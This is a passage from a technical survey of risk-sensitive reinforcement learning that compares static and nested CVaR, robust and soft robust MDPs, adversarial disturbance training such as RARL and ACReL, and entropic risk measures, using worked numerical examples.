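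Wang and colleagues analyze how well a learner keeps up with such changes when it repeatedly makes a decision and observes sampled costs. They compare its CVaR at each step with that of the best decision for that step. The average gap shrinks toward zero if the total change in the risk level and the cost function grows more slowly than the number of steps. The learner can therefore easily follow a gradual shift in one direction but not constant swings. Their bound on the gap is weaker when the lowest α is small, because the same change in α then changes CVaR more.

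In one paper's simulation, a parking lot adjusted its prices as α went from 0.5 to 0.8, and the prices settled near the new optimum. The paper calls this shift more conservative, but in its formula a larger α brings the objective closer to the mean. The target occupancy changed at the same time, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of the risk level.

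## Should risk be measured on the whole return or at every step?

So far, CVaR has applied once, to the return of the whole episode. This is static risk. Nested risk applies the measure again at every step, to the value of what follows. For an episode of three steps, the two objectives are

static: CVaR(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂)

nested: CVaR(r₀ + γ CVaR(r₁ + γ CVaR(r₂)))

with the same α throughout. Each inner CVaR is conditional on the state the agent has reached by then. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, suggest reading the nested formula from the inside out. CVaR turns the last reward into a single number for each state, that number is added to the reward before it, and the calculation moves back one step.

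This procedure amounts to a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR{ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) }

where s′ is the random next state. The standard Bellman equation has an expectation in place of CVaR, so an existing planning method needs only that one change. Static CVaR has no such equation in terms of the current state alone.

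### A fresh budget at every step

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that nested CVaR also corresponds to an adversary. Applying the dual form of CVaR inside the Bellman equation gives

V(s) = max over a, min over p of Σ p(s′) { r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) }

where the adversary's probabilities p must sum to 1 and satisfy 0 ≤ p(s′) ≤ p₀(s′ | s, a)/α, and p₀ is the original model. This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP. Osogami's proof starts at the last step and works backward. At each step, the reward collected so far is a known constant that shifts both objectives equally, so only the dual form is needed to match them.

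The theorem also covers weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. Osogami wanted this flexibility because a single small α lets the adversary rule out good next states. With a mixture, the adversary can make the worst next state much more likely while the good ones remain possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the equivalence for any nested coherent measure whose permitted reweightings depend only on the current state and action.

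The uncertainty set in these results is rectangular, meaning that the adversary chooses the transitions in each state independently of its choices in other states. According to Grand-Clément's notes, a set is rectangular if combining any two of its models, by following one in some states and the other in the rest, always produces a model that is also in the set.

Caps on each step's probabilities pass this test, but the trajectory budget of Chow and colleagues does not. With a budget of 10, one model may multiply a probability by 10 at the first step, and another may do so at the second. A model that combined both changes would multiply a trajectory's probability by 100, which exceeds the budget.

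*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) proves that rectangular uncertainty sets are the only ones compatible with dynamic programming, the state-by-state calculation that a Bellman equation allows. Nested risk, which permits this convenient calculation, therefore implies an adversary whose budget resets at every step.

### How caution compounds

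Suppose an episode has ten independent steps, each of which loses 1 with probability 0.1, and α is 0.1. The expected total loss is 1. The CVaR of the total loss is the mean over the worst tenth of episodes. Three or more losses occur in 7% of episodes, and episodes with two losses make up the rest of that tenth, so the CVaR is about 2.85. Nested CVaR instead takes the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which are all losses. Every step therefore counts as a loss of 1, and the total is 10, the same as the worst case.

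Ten losses in a row happen once in ten billion episodes, so static CVaR would need a risk level of 10⁻¹⁰ to give the same value. Nested CVaR gives that value at α = 0.1 because its adversary can multiply the probability of a loss by 10 at each of the ten steps.

The gap depends on the number of steps. The table gives losses, so a higher number is worse.

| Steps | Expected loss | Static, α = 0.1 | Nested, α = 0.1 | Static, α = 0.5 | Nested, α = 0.5 |
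|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.85 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.5 | 100 | 12.4 | 20 |

At α = 0.1, going from 10 steps to 100 raises static CVaR's excess over the expected loss from 1.85 to 5.5. The excess grows only about threefold, roughly the square root of the increase in length, because lucky and unlucky steps partly cancel within an episode. Nested CVaR evaluates each step separately and doesn't account for this cancellation, so its excess grows tenfold. A designer could compensate by raising the per-step level, but the right level depends on the horizon. To match static CVaR at α = 0.1, the level would need to be about 0.35 for 10 steps and 0.64 for 100.

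Compounding can make a favorable task look like a losing one. In an example by Gagne and Dayan, each stage gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise. When α is below 0.2, the CVaR of a single stage is negative, and each added stage lowers the nested value by the same amount. With ten stages and α = 0.15, the nested value is −3.3, although the worst 15% of episodes return 4.9 on average. An agent optimizing the nested objective would decline to play if it could.

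The nested score also depends on when the agent learns what happened. If the ten-step task revealed all its losses together at the end, there would be only one random transition, and nested CVaR would be 2.85 instead of 10, even though the distribution of returns would be the same. Grand-Clément's notes list this among the main problems with nested measures, which in general are not "law-invariant", meaning that their value can depend on more than the return distribution.

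Compounding does suit model errors that recur at every step. The true mean return is at least the nested CVaR as long as no transition probability is more than 1/α times its modeled value. A nested α of 1/1.02, or about 0.98, therefore covers the 2% error that exceeded a static budget of 5 over 100 transitions, however long the episode is.

Some uncertainty sets lie between these extremes. One, called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" in Grand-Clément's notes, limits how many times the adversary may depart from the model in an episode. If it may depart twice in the ten-step example, with a cap of 10 each time, the expected loss is 2 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.8, close to the static figure. Dynamic programming works again once the state includes the number of departures so far, but the policy may then need to know that number, which a real-world agent can rarely observe.

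### When static risk is the more cautious

Nested CVaR can be less pessimistic than static CVaR. Gagne and Dayan consider a chain of steps with a reward of 1 at the end and a 5% chance at each step that the episode ends with no reward. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR evaluates the chain as if this chance were 50%, so each step halves the value and a two-step chain is worth 0.25. In general, nesting divides the chance of failure at each step by α, as long as the result is below 1, so it has the same kind of effect as a lower discount factor.

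Static CVaR values the same two-step chain at only 0.025, because the total chance of failure is 9.75% and failures therefore make up almost all of the worst tenth of episodes. The static adversary also raises the first failure probability to 50%. If the agent survives, the static adversary's budget grows from 10 to 19, which is enough to raise the second failure probability to 95%, whereas the nested adversary's budget resets to 10.

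### Plans that the agent will not want to follow

A policy is time-consistent if the agent's risk measure still ranks it best at every later point in the episode. A policy that maximizes static CVaR may not be time-consistent. For example, suppose α is 0.2 and the robot has a 10% chance of a battery fault, which makes its return 0. If there is no fault, it chooses between a safe job with a return of 40 and a bold one with a return of 100 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise.

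| When the robot evaluates the jobs | Safe job | Bold job |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start, α = 0.2 | 20 | 9.5 |
| After finding no fault, α = 0.2 | 40 | 55 |
| After finding no fault, α = 1/9 | 40 | 19 |

Before the start, the best plan is to take the safe job, but when the robot finds that the battery works and applies CVaR at 0.2 to the rest of the episode, it prefers the bold job. Seen from the start, faults make up half of the worst fifth of episodes. The other half is a tenth of all episodes, or a ninth of those without a fault. The robot will therefore stick to its plan only if it lowers its risk level to 1/9 after finding that the battery works.

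*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) trains policies to offset financial risks. It cites Godin's 2016 proof that, under technical conditions, static CVaR is time-consistent with respect to a conditional CVaR whose level varies over time. These levels are hard to derive in practice, so the paper treats its static policy as a precommitment, a plan chosen at the start.

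Gagne and Dayan compare three ways to use CVaR over time. The precommitted form is static CVaR with the level adjusted along the way, which is why they count it as time-consistent. The fixed form applies the same α at every decision to the distribution of all future reward. In the battery example, it leads the robot to plan the safe job and then take the bold one. The third is nested CVaR.

Under the nested form, the robot also chooses the bold job, but it keeps to its original plan throughout. At the start, the bold job has a nested value of 27.5 and the safe job 20. Yet the worst fifth of the robot's episodes average 9.5, whereas the safe job would have given 20, so time consistency does not guarantee a better tail.

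Gagne and Dayan also simulated the three forms in a gridworld with random moves, where the direct path to the goal runs beside a pit of lava. At the same α, the nested policy went straight to the top of the grid before crossing. The precommitted policy took more risk at first and then kept farther from the pit, because each stretch of good luck lowered its adjusted risk level. Gagne and Dayan call this an inverted "house money" effect, whereas gamblers showing the usual effect bet more freely with their winnings. The fixed policy was less cautious than the nested one and did not become more cautious toward the end.

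In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the whole distribution of returns and can compute a CVaR for each action. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) shows that the usual way of choosing actions in this setting can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

### Why past rewards matter

The best policy for static CVaR may also need to depend on the rewards earned so far. Suppose a robot earns 0 or 30 in the morning with equal probability and then always reaches the same state. In the afternoon, it can take a safe job that pays 20 or a gamble that pays 0 or 50 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the best policy is to gamble after earning 0 and take the safe job after earning 30. This policy has a CVaR of 25, while a policy that doesn't depend on the morning's earnings can reach at most 20.

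After a poor morning, the episode will be in the worst half even if the robot takes the safe job, so only the average matters, and the gamble has the higher average. After a good morning, the safe job brings the total to 50 and keeps the episode out of the worst half. A nested policy always takes the safe job, because the morning's reward adds the same constant to every option and so their ranking stays the same. A static policy can take the morning into account if the state includes the reward so far, but this makes the problem larger.

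Switching to another coherent measure does not remove this conflict between static and nested risk. Shapiro and Li (2026) explain in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that a static measure equals a nested composition of law-invariant coherent measures only if it is the expectation or the worst case. A coherent measure between those two therefore forces a choice between measuring risk on the whole return and having an ordinary Bellman equation. Entropic risk avoids this conflict, but it is not coherent.

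Shapiro and Li also stress that time consistency depends on how the agent measures risk later. For any policy that no other policy beats uniformly, they construct later risk measures that make it time-consistent. A policy is therefore inconsistent only relative to some rule for re-evaluating it, such as keeping α at 0.2.

How much inconsistency matters depends on whether the agent re-evaluates its plan. A policy that is trained once and then run without replanning can carry out a plan chosen under static CVaR, provided it has the memory to do so, but an agent that replans during the episode might abandon that plan. Static CVaR is the right measure for a designer who cares about the worst episodes as a whole, and the ten-step example shows how far nested CVaR can differ from it. Nested CVaR makes more sense when the designer is worried about model error at every step, or when the agent must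 replan during the episode.

### An adversary that pays instead of facing a limit

The nested adversary can do anything within its cap at no cost and nothing beyond it. In a "soft" robust MDP, it may choose any transition model but pays a penalty for departing from the original one. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, write the problem as

max over π, min over P̂ of E[ Σ γᵗ { r(sₜ, aₜ) + γD(P̂ₜ, P) } ]

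where P is the original model, P̂ₜ is the adversary's model at step t, and D is the penalty for the difference between them at the current state and action. The adversary wants the total to be low, so a positive D counts against it.

Their equivalence theorem concerns convex risk measures, a broader class than coherent ones because doubling every return need not double the score. For returns, such a measure ρ has the dual form

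ρ(V) = min over P̂ of { E[V] under P̂ + D(P̂, P) }.

Zhang and colleagues apply ρ to the value of the next state at every step:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) { r(s, a) + γρ(V(s′)) }, summed over actions a.

The theorem states that if D is the penalty from the dual form of ρ, this value equals the value of the soft robust MDP for every policy that depends only on the current state. The optimal values are equal too. One deterministic policy of this kind is optimal for both problems, and the adversary has a best response that uses the same transition model at every step.

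Nested CVaR is the special case where D is 0 if no probability rises by a factor of more than 1/α, and infinite otherwise. Penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, gives nested entropic risk.

This definition measures risk only over the transitions and takes an ordinary average over the policy's random actions. Earlier definitions, called Markov risk measures, also count unlucky action choices as risk, so the adversary's options depend on the policy. The two definitions agree for deterministic policies.

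The difference matters for policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its value. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a differentiable risk measure, the gradient has the usual form:

∇V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where Q is the risk-adjusted value of taking an action in a state. The change is that the trajectories in this expectation come from the adversary's worst-case model for the current policy, not from the original model.

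They then prove "gradient domination" for a policy that stores a separate probability for every action in every state. This means that if no small change improves the policy, it is globally optimal, provided the worst-case model still visits every state. Markov risk measures can lack this property, so gradient ascent on them may stop at a poor policy.

With exact gradients, the method comes within ε of the best value after at most 16|A|M⁴ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) steps. Here |A| is the number of actions, and M is large if the agent rarely visits some state under the worst-case model. The same proof technique gives M² instead of M⁴ for an ordinary MDP, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the M⁴ is unavoidable. A version of the update also works for measures that are not differentiable everywhere, such as CVaR.

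The guarantee does not extend to gradients that the agent estimates from experience. The agent's samples come from the original model, but the formula requires trajectories from the worst-case model, which may often visit states that are rare in the data. For learning from a fixed dataset, Zhang and colleagues therefore use a different algorithm, which estimates values instead of policy gradients and handles only the Kullback–Leibler penalty.

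## How does a learned disturbance adversary differ from the one inside CVaR?

The adversary inside CVaR changes the probabilities of transitions, and its budget covers the whole episode. In robotics, adversarial training more often uses a second learned policy that applies forces to the robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They motivated it by CVaR but limited the adversary's force, and a force limit has no fixed relation to α.

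### Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning

RARL is based on the idea that many modeling errors act like extra forces. For example, if a floor has more friction than in the simulator, the effect is the same as an extra force opposing the motion at each point of contact. Pinto and colleagues train the policy to withstand forces chosen to do the most harm, instead of listing every parameter that might be wrong.

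At each step, the policy μ and the adversary ν both observe the state and act, and the simulator computes the next state from both actions. The policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, which makes this a zero-sum game:

max over μ, min over ν of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, fₜ) ]

where aₜ is the policy's action and fₜ is the adversary's force. Training alternates between the two players. The policy learns for several rounds while the adversary stays fixed, and then the adversary learns while the policy stays fixed. Both use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The adversary has to keep learning because the policy could otherwise overfit to one pattern of pushes.

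Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated bodies. The adversary could push the center of a pole balanced on a cart, the center of a swimmer, the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, or the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah". In the cart task, it learned to push a tilted pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the cart had to speed up more and might run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the policy could have slowed the cart.

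Pinto and colleagues start from a CVaR objective. They want to maximize a policy's expected return, averaged over the worst α fraction of possible transition models. This is a CVaR over models, whereas the CVaR of the return is over episodes. To avoid sampling many models to find the worst, they let the adversary find the hard cases and use its maximum force in place of α. They argue that a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile. They also warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the policy from completing the task.

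### A force limit is not a risk level

Godbout and colleagues call RARL's CVaR objective informal because nobody can link a range of forces to a specific α. Suppose, for example, that random gusts push a robot sideways, independently at each step and averaging zero. The return is minus the total push toward a dangerous edge. An adversary limited to 2 newtons pushes the robot toward the edge with full force at every step, which lowers the mean return by 2 per step. The table gives the α at which the CVaR of the return under gusts alone equals this lower mean.

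| Steps in the episode | Gusts with a standard deviation of 1 newton | Gusts with a standard deviation of 2 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |

The same force limit can therefore correspond to mild caution or to an α far below any a designer would choose. The matching α falls as the episode gets longer, because the adversary can push at full force on every step while random gusts partly cancel. It rises when the natural gusts are stronger, because a push of 2 newtons is less unusual. In a realistic task it would also differ between policies, since the same push harms some more than others. If the simulator has no gusts, no α matches, because CVaR then equals the mean at every level.

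In the special case of linear dynamics with quadratic costs, a game of this type is equivalent to optimizing exponential utility, which penalizes risk differently from CVaR. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* uses this equivalence.

In practice, the adversary's strength depends on both the force limit and how well it learns where and when to push. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied learned adversaries that corrupt what an agent observes. They found that the training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent often produced a weak one against another, so they tested each agent against 2,328 attackers, compared with 30 to 200 in earlier work. An agent that has faced only a few attackers may seem robust because those attackers were badly tuned.

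### Why worst-case forces can make a policy too cautious

A policy can be overly conservative even when training works perfectly, for two reasons that lie in the objective itself. One is that the limit on the learned adversary's disturbance applies separately at every step. Godbout and colleagues explain that if the adversary can reach its limit every time, a large limit may make the policy overly conservative, while a small one may give little protection. Under CVaR, the steps share one budget, so, as Chow and colleagues put it, "the worst cannot happen at each time."

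*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. A robot can recover from a strong push in open terrain, but the same push on the bridge can make crossing virtually impossible. The robot should take a slightly longer way around if there is one, but if the bridge is the only way to the goal, a policy trained against such pushes has no reason to try crossing. In the paper's gridworld, exact planning against a large set of disturbances produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal.

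The other cause is that a force limit doesn't depend on how likely a disturbance is. Suppose a gust strong enough to knock the robot off the bridge occurs on one crossing in 1,000. If the force limit allows this gust, a learned adversary can produce it on every crossing. The adversary in CVaR at α = 0.1 can raise the gust's probability to at most 1%, so crossing may still be worthwhile.

Some newer methods address one cause or the other. For self-driving cars, *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains an adversary that controls other traffic but must stay close to a model of how people drive. Its ideal attack reweights that model's probabilities, much as the adversary in CVaR does. Schott and colleagues instead adapt the attack strength to each state. Their adversary must leave the policy able to recover a chosen fraction of the gap between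 the worst-case and normal values. With that fraction at 0.3, the gridworld policy reached the goal again.

How much ordinary performance a policy loses depends on the task and the strength of the adversary. In *LiRA* (2024), a policy trained against a full-strength adversary performed about equally well at every level of disturbance, but its basic performance was low. A weaker adversary gave a better balance between robustness and basic performance. Pinto and colleagues found no general loss. Without disturbances, their best RARL policies scored 7% and 8% higher than ordinarily trained policies on the half-cheetah and the walker, and within about 1% of them on the other three bodies.

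### When the adversary disrupts learning

A policy can also perform poorly because the adversary has prevented it from learning. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the states that a simulated walker visited during RARL training. In many of them, the walker's torso was low and it had almost no forward speed, so the policy saw few examples of good walking.

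They then compared three adversaries. One attacked less when the walker was already in a risky state, one attacked more, and one ignored risk. The policy trained against the first had the highest returns and varied least between runs, while the policy trained against the second did worse than the one trained against the adversary that ignored risk.

CVaR's adversary does the opposite, because it concentrates on transitions that make a bad episode more likely. The result suggests that it may be hard to train a policy against an adversary that attacks most where the policy is weakest. It does not show that CVaR is the wrong objective, since Wu and colleagues measured average returns rather than returns in the worst episodes.

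An adversary that chooses whole training levels can cause a similar problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), policies trained on the levels with the lowest expected return failed even on ordinary levels. The adversary probably found levels where the policy never received any reward, including some that no policy could solve, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

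The alternating updates also cause trouble. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that in systems that are hard to stabilize, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller. Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed that RARL can fail even in a simple linear system where both players know their exact gradients. In their example, the initial controller shrinks any deviation by 37% per step when there is no disturbance. As the adversary improves against this controller, the system becomes unstable and deviations grow.

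With a more robust initial controller, the system stayed stable through the adversary's first round of training. But the policy itself then made the system unstable when it trained for too long against that fixed adversary. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that training converges in this linear setting if it starts from a controller that already withstands the worst disturbance, the policy takes one small step at a time, and the adversary fully re-optimizes after each step.

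Other methods weaken the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) starts with an adversary that chooses its attacks imperfectly and makes it more rational as training proceeds. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) rewards the adversary for the ratio of the policy's total cost to the total squared force. Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the adversary's reward only if the cost more than quadruples.

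The experiments used balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per method. On a single pendulum, plain RARL did about as well as ordinary training without a disturbance, and slightly better than the ratio method under a strong push. On a harder double pendulum, the ratio method had about half of RARL's cost under a constant push of 4 units. For pushes of up to 2 units, training with random forces also beat RARL, so a learned adversary is not always better than simple noise.

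### What a force can do that reweighting cannot

An important advantage of a force adversary over the one in CVaR is that it can cause events that never occur in the original simulator. In a deterministic physics simulator, the adversary in CVaR has no transition probabilities to change, but RARL's adversary can still tip the pole over from any position. The policy therefore learns to recover from tilts it would otherwise never encounter.

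Training against a disturbance adversary can help with errors that are not forces. Pinto and colleagues trained policies with one setting of mass and friction and tested them with others, and the RARL policies generally did better than ordinary ones. The training can also help with forces stronger than the adversary's. In Lee and Lee's experiments, the ratio method's adversary could apply at most 5 units of force to the double pendulum, but the trained policy had the lowest cost of all the methods under a constant push of 6.

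The benefit still depends on how well the chosen forces resemble the real error. When Lee and Lee doubled the mass of the upper link and halved that of the lower one, the ratio method had a cost of 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method trained against interference with the motor commands. Neither CVaR nor RARL protects against every kind of error. CVaR requires the designer to model randomness, while RARL requires deciding where an adversary may push and how hard.

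### Training an adversary with CVaR's budget

Godbout and colleagues' method, ACReL, keeps RARL's two learned players but gives the adversary CVaR's budget of η = 1/α for the whole episode. At each step, the adversary receives the probabilities of the possible next states and its remaining budget ηₜ, and multiplies each probability by a factor δ of at most ηₜ. The game then divides the budget by the factor for the transition that occurred. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method that also uses this whole-episode budget.

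A neural network does not automatically respect these limits, so ACReL corrects its output in two stages. It first rescales the factors so that the new probabilities sum to 1. If the largest factor δ* still exceeds the budget, it moves all the factors toward 1:

new δ = 1 + (ηₜ − 1)(δ − 1) / (δ* − 1).

The largest factor then equals the budget, and the probabilities still sum to 1. On the delivery robot's Short route, for example, an adversary with a budget of 5 might try to raise the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.8, using factors of 8 for failure and 0.22 for success. The correction changes these factors to 5 and 0.56, which is the best attack within the budget.

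Godbout and colleagues' bound for approximate equilibria follows from the equivalence between CVaR and this adversary. A policy's expected return against its worst adversary is its CVaR, so if that return is within ε of the equilibrium value, the policy's CVaR is within ε of the best achievable.

The bound refers to the worst adversary within the budget, which may be stronger than the trained one. If the trained adversary is weak, the return against it will be higher than the policy's CVaR. Averaging the worst α fraction of the policy's returns without an adversary gives the CVaR itself, but doesn't show how much better another policy could do.

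ACReL's policies also act only on the current state, but the best policy for static CVaR may need to know the reward so far, as in the example of the robot with the morning and afternoon jobs. Godbout and colleagues accept this limitation because such policies usually reach a high CVaR in practice. Rigter and colleagues found that policies that plan with the remaining budget can still be needlessly cautious, even when the budget is exact.

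The claim that training converges to the equilibrium needs the much stronger assumption that the reward and transition functions are smooth and convex. Godbout and colleagues concede that convexity is restrictive, but note that other work on such games also assumes it and that methods often do well without it. Their proof takes the expected return to be convex in the policy and concave in the adversary, but the standard theorem for a maximizing policy and a minimizing adversary needs the reverse. Neither condition holds in general for the weights of a neural network, so the convergence claim gives little assurance in practice.

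### The lava gridworld

Godbout and colleagues tested ACReL in a small gridworld where the shortest path to the goal runs beside lava. The reward is −0.035 for each step, 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. An episode lasts at most 40 steps, and the agent makes a random move 10% of the time. The adversary had a budget of 1, 25 or 100, which corresponds to α = 1, 0.04 or 0.01. It changed the probabilities of the four moves, because early attempts to let it change the full distribution over next states had failed.

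If the random move is equally likely to go in any direction, a slip toward the lava normally has a probability of 2.5%. An adversary with a budget of 25 can raise this to 62.5% once. With a budget of 100, it can make the slip certain and still have 2.5 of its budget left for later.

The comparison method, IQN-CVaR, learns the quantiles of the return and uses them to choose actions with a high CVaR, without an adversary. Both methods learned paths farther from the lava as α fell. At α = 0.04, ACReL came closer than IQN-CVaR to the exactly computed best path, and at the other two levels both were slightly too cautious. ACReL took about three hours per run and IQN-CVaR about one, partly because ACReL runs two networks at every step.

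Training was unstable for both methods. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with a policy that walked to a wall and stayed there.

| Method | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

These counts leave out runs in which the agent learned to go straight into the lava. With ten runs per setting, only the gap between 1 and 8 failures is large, and it mostly disappeared when IQN-CVaR trained for longer. ACReL also failed twice at α = 1, where a budget of 1 means the adversary has no effect, so the adversary cannot be the only cause of the failures. Godbout and colleagues suspect poor exploration, since the agent sees only its own coordinates and has to find the goal by chance.

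The trained adversary was most active at the start of the episode, when the agent was close to the lava. When its budget was larger, it sometimes saved part of it for later. It made random moves less likely than usual while the agent was far from both the lava and the goal, then attacked again when the agent had to pass near the lava to reach the goal.

Godbout and colleagues interpret the quiet phase as a way for the adversary to recover budget. But the adversary cannot build up budget on purpose, so it can only save what it has for dangerous places.

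## Do other risk measures give a better control on caution?

CVaR limits its adversary by capping how much more likely each trajectory can become. Other risk measures set a different limit, which changes how cautious the policy is and how hard the best policy is to find. Entropic risk is the easiest to optimize, but the amount of caution a given parameter value produces depends on the scale of the rewards. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) removes that dependence and suits some modeling errors better than CVaR, but it is much more cautious at the same α.

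### An adversary that pays for its changes

Entropic risk with parameter β > 0 is

ERM(Z) = −(1/β) ln E[e^(−βZ)].

The exponential gives low returns more weight, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of return. The dual form shows the adversary:

ERM(Z) = min over Q of { E[Z] under Q + KL(Q, P)/β }

where P is the original distribution of trajectories and Q is the adversary's. KL(Q, P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. This adversary has no cap. It pays for every change, and a larger β makes changes cheaper. Its best attack multiplies each trajectory's probability by a factor proportional to e^(−βZ), so good outcomes become rarer but never impossible. Soft robust MDPs with a Kullback–Leibler penalty apply the same idea at every step.

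For the three routes at β = 0.02, the attack looks like this:

| Route | Chance of failure, before and after | Mean after | Penalty paid | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1, 0.86 | −71.7 | 79.2 | 7.5 |
| Middle | 0.05, 0.28 | 42.0 | 14.1 | 56.1 |
| Long | 0, 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Middle wins at this β. Short wins when β is below 0.0067, and Long wins when it is above 0.0375.

These thresholds hold only for returns in the table's units. If β stays at 0.02, multiplying all the rewards by 10 makes the robot switch to Long, and dividing them by 10 makes it switch to Short. The same scaling would multiply every route's CVaR by the same factor, so the ranking of routes by CVaR wouldn't change. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) counts this dependence on scale as one of two main drawbacks of entropic risk. The other is that β is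 hard to interpret or to relate to VaR and CVaR.

### From exponential costs to worst-case control

Exponential criteria are much older than CVaR. Howard and Matheson introduced them for MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972) and showed how to find the best policies by value iteration and policy iteration. A year later, Jacobson studied them for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise. In the ordinary version of that problem, the best controller is the same as if there were no noise. According to Coraluppi and Marcus in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (1998), Jacobson found that this no longer holds in its original form when the cost is exponential.

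Work in the 1980s linked the exponential criterion to worst-case design. An H-infinity controller keeps a linear system from amplifying the energy of any disturbance by more than a set factor, and many controllers can meet such a bound. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, showed that the one that maximizes a certain entropy integral is also the best controller for the exponential criterion. A controller designed for random noise can therefore also guarantee a limit on the effect of deliberate disturbances. The amplification factor resembles the ratio of cost to squared force that Lee and Lee's adversary maximizes.

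Coraluppi and Marcus made the connection for MDPs with finitely many states. As β grows, the exponential of the worst outcome dominates the average, and the objective approaches the worst case. If the worst return m has probability p, then

m ≤ ERM(Z) ≤ m + ln(1/p)/β.

Entropic risk for Short is therefore within 2.3/β of −100. As β approaches 0, it tends to the mean, so entropic risk covers the same range as CVaR.

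Coraluppi and Marcus nevertheless argue that risk-sensitive control does not effectively trade off the mean against the worst case. They propose minimizing the expected cost subject to a bound on the worst-case cost. A fourth route, which returns 70 with probability 0.99 and −100 with probability 0.01, illustrates their point. Short has the same worst case and a higher mean, 80 against 68.3, so a designer who cares only about these two numbers should prefer Short. But entropic risk at β = 0.02 ranks the fourth route higher, with a score of 57.3 against 7.5 for Short.

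The fourth route also scores higher under CVaR at α = 0.2, by 61.5 to 0, because failures there are ten times rarer. Most designers would want that route. The objection matters only to a designer who cares about the worst outcome, however unlikely.

### Why entropic risk is easy to optimize

The exponential of a sum is a product:

e^(−β(r₀ + r₁)) = e^(−βr₀) × e^(−βr₁).

Under entropic risk, reward that the agent has already earned multiplies the exponential score of every available action by the same factor. The agent can therefore ignore past reward when choosing an action, and a Bellman equation works for the return of the whole episode. Petrik points out that, among measures that depend only on the return distribution, only entropic risk and its two limits, the mean and the worst case, have this property.

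With discounting, the equation is

V(s, t) = max over a of ERM{ r(s, a) + γV(s′, t + 1) }, with parameter βγᵗ.

The parameter shrinks at later steps because later rewards are on a smaller scale. The best policy therefore depends on the time as well as the state, and it comes closer to maximizing the mean as the episode goes on.

The drawback of this convenience is that entropic risk can't make the robot's caution depend on what it has already earned. In the earlier example, the robot earns 0 or 30 in the morning and then chooses between a safe job that pays 20 and a gamble on 0 or 50. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, the best policy gambles only after a poor morning. Under entropic risk, whatever the robot earned in the morning, it gambles if β is below about 0.016 and takes the safe job if β is higher.

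Su and colleagues remove the discount factor and assume that every episode eventually ends. The best policy for entropic risk then uses the same rule at every step, provided its value is finite. Suppose a robot loses 1 per step and has a 10% chance of finishing at each step. It loses 10 on average, and an average of about 38 in the worst 5% of episodes. But its entropic risk is minus infinity for any β above about 0.105, because each extra step then multiplies an episode's exponential weight, e^(β × loss), by more than enough to offset the episode's lower probability.

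### EVaR gives the adversary a Kullback–Leibler budget

EVaR limits the size of the attack instead of charging for it. Ni and Lai, in *EVaR Optimization for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, state its dual form for costs. For returns, it is

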